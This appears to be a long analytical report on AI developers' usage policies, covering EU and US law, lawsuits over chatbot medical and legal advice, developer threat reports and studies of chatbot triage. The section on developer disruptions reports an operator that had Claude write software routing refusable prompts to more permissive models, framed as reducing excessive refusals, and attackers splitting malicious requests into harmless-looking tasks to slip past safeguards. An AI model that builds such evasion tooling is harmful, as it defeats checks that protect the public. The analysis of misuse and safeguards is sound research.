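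An operator that builds its own recruitment product through an API is the provider under the EU AI Act from the start. The developer must still give the operator the documentation the Act requires for general-purpose models, including the acceptable use policy. Klyman points out that the Act requires developers to disclose these policies but not to enforce them. China's 2023 interim rules do require providers to act against illegal uses, by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service.

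The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. The Act's high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants today may be breaking the developer's policy, or a law on discrimination or data protection, without yet breaching the Act's high-risk duties.

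A new EU directive on product liability will give people harmed by AI a more direct remedy. It treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person, and courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. A disclaimer about medical advice should therefore carry less weight than it does in an American court. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property but excludes purely financial loss, so it would help a patient injured by taking the wrong dose but not a tenant who lost her deposit.

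### Breach of terms as a defence: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included discussions of self-harm methods (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of service. Its filing attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Futurism). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Gizmodo).

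Someone who breaks a contract doesn't normally lose the right to sue over an injury. The breach matters mainly as evidence of misuse, and in California misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The usage policy may hurt OpenAI on this point, because banning a use in writing shows that the company expected some people to try it. The ban is more useful to OpenAI as evidence that Adam shared the fault, which would reduce an award without cancelling it. If a jury valued the loss at $1 million and assigned Adam 30 per cent of the fault, the family would receive $700,000. A jury might assign much less fault to a 16-year-old in distress.

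No court appears to have ruled on this defence. In February 2026 the San Francisco court grouped Raine with other cases against OpenAI (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). There were twelve in all, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

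Courts may decide these cases on other questions before they reach the terms of service. Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service". In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida case about another teenager's suicide, the judge allowed product claims to proceed because they concerned specific design features. The judge also was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The case settled before the court reached the merits of the product claims, according to Mondaq, so it has limited value as precedent. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it does not readily apply to text that a company's own model writes.

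Plaintiffs who allege a defective design usually have to address whether a safer design was feasible. National Law Review notes that this is difficult when the product is a language model, because no programmer wrote the sentence that caused the harm and developers often can't explain why the model produced it. Families can instead point to the design of the software around the model, such as whether it ends a conversation or alerts someone when a user describes a suicide plan. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that others share the fault.

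### Suits over medical advice

Other lawsuits involve the kind of good-faith question that usage policies handle least well. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax and kratom and suggested that he could add Benadryl, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports that they call the chatbot an unlicensed medical adviser.

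Another couple allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. They argue that this was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

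These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute what the chatbot said or whether it caused the harm. If they are accurate, the tapering schedule is a clear example of tailored advice. OpenAI's rule on professional involvement probably didn't apply, because the woman was asking for herself. The company can still point to its terms, which tell users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. A court would have to decide how much weight to give that warning when the company's own product provided a detailed schedule.

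State governments have challenged the contrast between warnings and marketing more directly. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also argue that it falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

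A usage policy is a weak defense against this kind of claim. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public, so they don't need to show that it owed a particular patient a duty or that she followed the terms. American consumer law has also long held that small print doesn't correct a misleading headline. But a state has to prove that OpenAI made the alleged statements and that they were false, and a general statement about safety may be too vague to be proved false.

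### Unlicensed legal practice: Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The insurer suing in Nippon Life v. OpenAI had never agreed to OpenAI's terms or used ChatGPT in the dispute. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her that she had signed a release. She then allegedly uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". The insurer says that ChatGPT agreed with her, and that she then dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings, one of them with an invented citation (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

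Nippon Life (2026) sued in the federal court in Chicago in March, making three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** The insurer has to show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, causing a loss.
- **Abuse of process.** This requires an ulterior purpose and an improper use of the court's procedures. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI aided Dela Torre in this.
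- **Unlicensed practice of law.** Illinois courts define legal practice to include preparing court papers and "all advice to clients".

The plaintiff is seeking $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI broke Illinois law, and an order barring the company from practising law in the state, according to a separate National Law Review article. Depending on its wording, that order could affect everyone in Illinois who asks ChatGPT to draft a legal document.

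OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)), and that users agree not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice (RTÉ). The second argument might work against a claim by Dela Torre, but it is weak against Nippon Life, which made no such agreement.

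OpenAI's other defence is that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions are compatible, since a calculator can be useful without intending anything. Nippon Life responds more convincingly that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It alleges that the company showed intent in how it trained the model and knew of Dela Torre's conversations through its monitoring. The monitoring claim seems weak, because automated checks for abuse don't mean that anyone at OpenAI had read her settlement.

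The licensing claim doesn't depend on intent in the same way, and Daily Journal calls it the most novel and doctrinally difficult part of the case. Illinois has a statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed persons from practising law, and another from 1917 that bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish considers the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied on the older one, so the court may have to decide whether a rule written for unlicensed individuals covers a company's software.

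Older cases about self-help products offer OpenAI some support. A non-lawyer was convicted in 1967 for publishing a book of advice on estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on appeal on First Amendment grounds, according to Bloomberg Government. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court held that the website LegalZoom was not practising law when it filled in forms with customers' answers. ChatGPT allegedly did more for Dela Torre than the book or LegalZoom did for their users, by reading her lawyer's letter, assessing his advice and choosing arguments for her motion.

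Nippon Life's complaint also cites OpenAI's usage policy against the company. It states that OpenAI amended its policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice, which its terms had not prohibited before. National Law Review interprets this as an attempt to show that OpenAI recognised the danger and responded with a disclaimer instead of changing the system. The complaint is wrong about the earlier policies, which had restricted tailored legal advice since at least February 2023. Correcting this error might not help OpenAI much, because the older restriction suggests that the company foresaw the risk well before Dela Torre asked her first question. The 2023 policy could also be more useful to Nippon Life than the 2025 one, because a federal rule of evidence limits the use of later precautions to prove fault.

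The case was still pending in October 2026. The outcome matters a great deal to people without lawyers. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people representing themselves. If Nippon Life wins on licensing, a disclaimer would not protect a developer, because a client's consent doesn't make unlicensed practice legal. Developers would have to restrict what their models draft, at least in Illinois. If OpenAI wins, opponents and courts will still bear the cost of answering bad AI-written motions, unless judges make the people who file them pay.

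### Laws with public penalties

Legislators have also written rules that resemble parts of the usage policies. Illinois's 2025 therapy law bars anyone from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides the service. The professional may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make independent treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Nevada and Utah also restrict AI in therapy, according to Baker Donelson.

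California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and operators from using terms that falsely suggest the AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law resembles OpenAI's ban on claiming credentials, and an app that called its chatbot "Dr Lee" would probably break both. Tennessee followed in July 2026 with a law against advertising an AI system as able to act as a qualified mental health professional.

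California's Senate Bill 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had already acted against a legal chatbot without an AI-specific statute. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check its work. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs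 like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Main sanction | What an affected individual can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage policy | The developer | Warnings, limits, loss of access | Usually nothing under the policy itself |
| Illinois therapy law | State professional regulator | Up to $10,000 per violation | No claim created by the law; she can complain to the regulator |
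| California AB 489 | Health licensing boards | Court orders and other board sanctions; each use of a banned term counts separately | No claim created by the law |
| Tennessee mental health law | State attorney general and individuals | Civil penalties | Damages under the state's consumer protection law |
| California SB 243 | Individuals whom a violation injures | Damages and court orders | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
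| DoNotPay order | FTC | Payment; further penalties for breaking the order | No right to sue under it |

A regulator has a large advantage over a developer in gathering evidence. Illinois officials can investigate a therapy service and demand records that could show whether a licensed therapist was involved, while Anthropic mostly sees the conversation. An operator also can't avoid a public rule by switching models, and the rule applies to developers' own products as well as their customers'.

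The laws are much narrower, however. AB 489 doesn't stop a chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose, as long as it doesn't pose as a doctor. The DoNotPay order restricts what the company may claim but still lets it sell legal documents that no lawyer has read. OpenAI's policy would forbid this where the service amounts to licensed advice. For a clinic's dosing chatbot or a tenants' advice site, the developer's policy may be the most specific existing rule about review.

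A patient can't enforce that rule, but she may be able to use it if she sues the clinic for negligence. She would have to show that the clinic took less care than a reasonable clinic would have. American courts often let plaintiffs cite industry standards and safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though a breach doesn't by itself prove negligence. Her lawyer could show the jury that the clinic had promised Anthropic that a qualified person would check every dose, and then ask whether one had checked hers.

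## Whether usage policies reduce harm

The effect of a usage policy is the difference between the harm that occurs and the harm that would have occurred without it. Counts of bans and warnings measure how active a developer is, not how much harm its policy prevents. The main public evidence on deliberate misuse comes from developers' reports on the operations they have disrupted. For harm from good-faith use, experiments in which members of the public use a chatbot to make a medical decision are more informative.

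### What developers stopped, and when

In some of the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, its safeguards worked early. In May, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. In many others, the harm had begun before Anthropic closed the accounts. A Russian espionage group, for example, had already taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Someone in Bangladesh had generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

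Anthropic's report and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describe what some people did after a refusal or a ban.

| Operation | What the developer did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Platform serving virus researchers | Anthropic blocked the requests and banned the accounts | The operator returned within days and later sent sensitive prompts to other models |
| Campaign against a Japanese politician | ChatGPT refused to help plan it | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |
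| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Anthropic banned the account of the person building it | The system kept running on local models |
| Missile developers in Yemen | Anthropic blocked many of their requests and banned the accounts | They had already built simulation software that works without Claude |

The operator of the researchers' platform tested its software with prompts that Claude normally rejects. The test failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

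A refusal can still reduce harm if what the user turns to instead is slower or less capable. The Japanese campaign attracted very little attention, but probably more because of social media companies than because of ChatGPT. The operators themselves reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

Suppose a developer bans 100 fraudsters, each of whom would have stolen $1,000. If 30 give up, 50 carry on elsewhere as before, and 20 switch to a worse model and steal half as much, the victims lose $60,000 instead of $100,000. The ban prevents 40 per cent of the harm, even though the developer can report banning all 100 fraudsters.

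Developers try to keep banned users from returning. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic shares information with other companies, which could make switching models harder. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

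### How much harm the model added

A ban can prevent only the harm that depended on the model. In one Russian operation, a single prompt to ChatGPT produced seven posts for the social network X, and OpenAI found six of them online. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The audience for each post depended much more on the account than on who or what wrote it, so the operators might have reached nearly as many people without ChatGPT by writing the posts themselves.

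In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian front organisation in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, and had not previously disrupted an operation at that level (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Local employees, who seemed unaware of the Russian connection, had produced much of the organisation's published research themselves (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Losing ChatGPT may have inconvenienced the operators without reducing their influence much.

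The models contributed more in other cases. The missile developers in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers, and Claude did most of the engineering for the Malian surveillance system. A ban in the first week would have hindered these projects much more than a ban after the software was finished.

### The cases that developers miss

Developers can describe only the malicious operations they find, and these may be the careless ones. Some Cambodian scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs but named their institutions in conversations with Claude. Anthropic considers open malice a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small,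 harmless-looking tasks.

Even among detected cases, researchers tend to study those with the most evidence. For example, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the accounts it banned in that period, and it chose them because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

The losses are also uncertain. OpenAI relied mainly on what the Cambodian scammers typed into ChatGPT about their earnings, and it could not verify their claims of making thousands of dollars a day. Scammers reporting to a boss may have reason to exaggerate their earnings.

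Missing cases can also make policies look less effective than they are. People who give up after one refusal leave almost nothing to investigate, as do those who never open an account because of the rules. The reports therefore can't show what share of deliberate misuse developers prevent, but they do show that refusals and bans sometimes stop or delay it, and that determined people often find another way.

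### From fraudsters to clinics and law firms

The case closest to legal advice involved at least six fake law firms that offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, but also to forge attorney registration records and a New York bar membership card. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then demanded fees in advance. OpenAI banned the accounts under its prohibition on fraud. Its separate rule requiring a licensed professional's involvement in tailored legal advice probably made no difference to people willing to impersonate lawyers.

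The evidence on fraud is a poor guide to how a real clinic would react to a ban. A clinic has patients, staff and an address, so it can't easily come back under a false name, and switching to another developer is harder for it than for a scammer with a free account.

Misuse is also hard to detect in high-risk uses such as healthcare. One Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for military customers by asking for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic found this kind of misuse particularly hard to identify because each request seemed mundane. A clinic's request for a diagnosis is just as ordinary, whether or not a nurse will check the diagnosis.

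### People using chatbots for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

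The researchers randomly divided 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom into four groups. Three groups each used a different model, and the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
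| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 69 per cent of their conversations with participants. Participants named one in fewer than 35 per cent of their answers, so more of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

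The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of these. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

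Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34 per cent of which were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39 per cent were relevant, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports expert criticism that comparing the models alone with people using them is somewhat misleading. The models received a complete description that doctors had written, and a real patient doesn't know which details matter. The control group provides a fairer comparison, because it shows what people would do without a chatbot. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, this would correspond to about 47 per cent in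 the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the best response, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

However, the participants weren't ill, and people may take more care over their own symptoms than over an invented patient's. All three models also date from 2024. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model's test scores can mislead than it is of how often people make mistakes when using chatbots today.

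### Newer products and legal questions

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined OpenAI's more recent health product using 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 recommendations. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies, which included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

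The test involved no real users, but one result suggests that real users might do worse. People often play down their symptoms, and ChatGPT Health was more likely to suggest less urgent care when the person in a case did so, or mentioned relatives or friends who did, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. ChatGPT Health was also less likely to refer users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line if they described a specific plan than if they didn't.

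Neither experiment shows how well people decide with the models of late 2026. The Sichuan hospital trial used real patients, but it measured prescriptions and tests, so it doesn't establish whether anyone made a better decision. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a randomised trial in China that could help. It compares the decisions people make using a model to their own first guesses and to the decisions of people who use a search engine, so it can separate the benefit of a chatbot from the benefit of looking anything up.

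A tenant who asks about an eviction notice has much the same problem as Bean's participants. She may not know that it matters whether the landlord posted the notice or handed it to her, and a model that doesn't prompt her for this detail may give the wrong deadline. But the medical figures don't transfer directly to law, because a tenant can often paste in the notice, which may contain the important facts, while a patient has to describe her symptoms.

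The court records lack a comparison group. The American cases in which people representing themselves relied on AI fabrications show that a chatbot can mislead people who act in good faith, but not how those people would have fared without one, or how many others a chatbot helped. A legal version of Bean's experiment could provide this comparison. Housing lawyers would agree on the correct response to several eviction notices, and researchers would randomly assign people to use a chatbot, a search engine or a tenants' advice line. They could then count how many people in each group identified the right deadline and defence.

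### A rule that covers only operators

Bean's participants played people seeking advice for themselves, whom the rules on professional review probably don't cover. The experiment gives little reason to extend the rules to such people. If they couldn't ask a chatbot, many would use a search engine instead, and the participants who did so were no better at choosing what to do than those who used a chatbot. They were better at naming the condition, though, so chatbots may still have a drawback that doesn't show in what people choose to do.

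A nurse who reviews a chatbot's draft reply may see only what the patient typed. If the patient didn't mention that her headache came on suddenly, the nurse could miss a haemorrhage and approve a reply suited to an ordinary headache.

Even a perfect reply can fail if the patient misunderstands it. The advice is reviewed before it reaches her, so nobody checks whether she understood it. A clinic could have the chatbot ask her at the end what she plans to do next, and alert a nurse if she plans to wait when the advice was to go to hospital.

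Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with a varied group of real users before offering them to the public. Anthropic's two safeguards, review and disclosure, don't require this. The researchers also found that exam questions and simulated patients were poor substitutes for such testing. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on relevant exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. Simulated patients, played by another model, did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted the participants' results.

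A usage policy could ask an operator to show that patients make better decisions with its chatbot than with a search engine. Showing this would be expensive for a small clinic, but a company that supplies the same chatbot to 40 clinics would need to do it only once for each major version.

### Whether companies comply more than individuals

Klyman argues that usage policies may limit what companies do, because companies avoid legal risk, but are unlikely to change the average person's behaviour. He offers no data on how either group behaves. The argument is plausible for a large hospital, whose lawyers review its contracts. It is less convincing for a start-up without a lawyer, which may know no more about the policy than an individual user does.

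Klyman suggests that some developers leave out use restrictions because customers' lawyers might otherwise recommend a different model. If he is right, customers take these policies seriously, but some respond by choosing a developer without one. A hospital could do this without breaking any rule, and its patients would get no extra protection from usage policies.

Some lawyers have filed invented citations despite the risk of fines and professional discipline, which is evidence against relying too much on fear of legal consequences. Employees in a hurry may take legal risks that their organisation wants to avoid.

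Compliance prevents harm only if it changes what someone does. Klyman points out that most users are not bad actors and may follow a policy because they have no interest in generating prohibited content. A clinic that already had a nurse check its advice complies with Anthropic's rule without changing anything, so the rule does not make its patients safer.

Researchers could test the argument by surveying organisations that buy AI about specific changes. A hospital's purchasing manager, for example, could say whether the usage policy led the hospital to hire a reviewer, drop a feature or choose another model. Researchers would need to check some of the answers against the hospital's records, because a manager who skips review has a good reason not to admit it. They should also include small operators, since a survey of companies with purchasing departments can easily miss them.

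### Useful services that nobody builds

A policy can also cause harm by preventing something useful. Klyman gives the example of organisations that help people use illegal drugs more safely. In 2024, five of the policies he studied restricted content about illegal drugs, and he argues that such rules affect these organisations as well as dealers. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to heavy machinery that risked death or injury, without defining "heavy machinery". A company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken this rule.

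Developers can reduce this problem by drafting their policies more carefully. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* reports that the November 2026 version clarifies that no industry is excluded if its uses comply. Under a vaguer policy, a cautious lawyer at a drug charity might have advised against using Claude.

The cost of requiring review is harder to see, because a clinic that decides not to launch a chatbot never appears in any count of violations. Suppose that 1,000 patients contact a group of clinics at night, and that without a chatbot 60 of them wait too long to seek urgent care. An unreviewed chatbot reduces this to 40, and one with a nurse checking each reply reduces it to 25. The developer then requires review. Some clinics hire a nurse and the rest switch the chatbot off. If c is the share of patients whose clinics hire a nurse, the number who wait too long is

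25c + 60(1 − c).

This number is below 40 only if more than about 57 per cent of patients belong to clinics that hire a nurse. If only half do, it is 42.5, and the rule does slightly more harm than good even though every clinic obeys it.

The result depends on an unreviewed chatbot being better than none. Bean's experiment casts doubt on that, at least for the models tested. If the unreviewed chatbot left 65 patients waiting too long, requiring review would help no matter how many clinics switched the chatbot off. A developer deciding whether to require review therefore needs evidence on how patients fare without a chatbot as well as on how often the chatbot is wrong.

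A usage policy with strict rules for operators but none for individuals could move some people from a partly supervised service to an unsupervised one. Patients whose clinic switches off its chatbot may ask ChatGPT or Claude directly. Those models can't see the clinic's records, and no clinic would be responsible for their answers.

### A study that could measure the effect

The threat reports and the medical experiments cannot show how much harm a usage policy prevents, because they do not compare operators that are subject to a policy with similar operators that are not. Klyman's survey cannot show this either, because it compares the policies' wording.

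One way to find out is to follow operators before and after a rule change, alongside similar operators whom the change doesn't affect. The estimated effect is

(affected operators after − before) − (comparison operators after − before).

Suppose serious errors fall from 12 to 7 per 1,000 messages at clinics subject to a new review rule, and from 11 to 9 at other clinics. The drop is 5 in the first group and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the rule is 3 fewer errors per 1,000 messages. Subtracting the second group's drop removes the effect of changes that all the clinics shared, such as better models. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the groups' error rates over several months before the rule began.

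It is difficult to find a suitable rule change to study. Anthropic's revision of November 2026 is the most recent, but OpenAI's took effect eight days later, so OpenAI's customers would make a poor comparison group. Anthropic made a larger change in June 2024, when it introduced its high-risk requirements, but many clinics may not have kept their messages from that time. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it was limiting these requirements to consumer-facing uses, which would let researchers study what happens when some employers conclude that a rule no longer applies to their internal decisions.

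OpenAI's business contracts may offer a better way to test whether a usage policy reduces harm. The version of the policy that binds a customer can depend on when its contract last renewed, so a hospital that renews in December could have to follow a new rule six months before one that renews in June. Both would be using the same model, so a difference in harm between them could not come from the model. But the hospitals would have to know which version applied to them, and one that followed the latest policy on OpenAI's website instead would make the comparison less clear.

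A developer could get the clearest answer by randomising its enforcement. It could take 400 clinics that offer medical advice, audit 200 randomly chosen ones in January and audit the rest in July. Every clinic would eventually be audited, and until July any consistent difference between the groups would come from the audits. A third group that received only a reminder of the rule would show whether clinics were breaking it because they didn't know about it.

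Researchers would need to measure several outcomes:

- the share of high-risk messages that a qualified person reviewed before the patient saw them
- serious errors that reached patients, as judged by doctors who don't know which group a clinic belongs to
- what patients did next, including doses taken, urgent visits and delays in seeking care
- services that clinics withdrew, and how long patients waited for an answer.

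For legal services, the third measure could be missed deadlines and cases that tenants lost because they didn't respond.

Serious errors are rare, so the study would have to be large. Doctors would need to read about 34,000 messages from each group in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference of 3 errors per 1,000 in the earlier example. They would need to read more if the errors were concentrated in a few clinics. At three minutes per message, reading 34,000 from each group in each period would take about 6,800 hours. Researchers could reduce the work by having doctors read only messages that mention a drug or recommend waiting, where serious errors are more likely.

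Developers hold much of the data needed to study whether usage policies reduce harm. They would have to tell researchers which operators offer medical or legal advice, which version of the policy applied to each and when, and which operators received a warning or lost access. They would also have to identify operators that left, since a clinic that switched developers would otherwise appear to have stopped causing harm. Klyman suggests that researchers could work with companies, survey users or ask them to donate their chat logs. Donated logs could reveal errors in the advice, but not whether a nurse had checked it.
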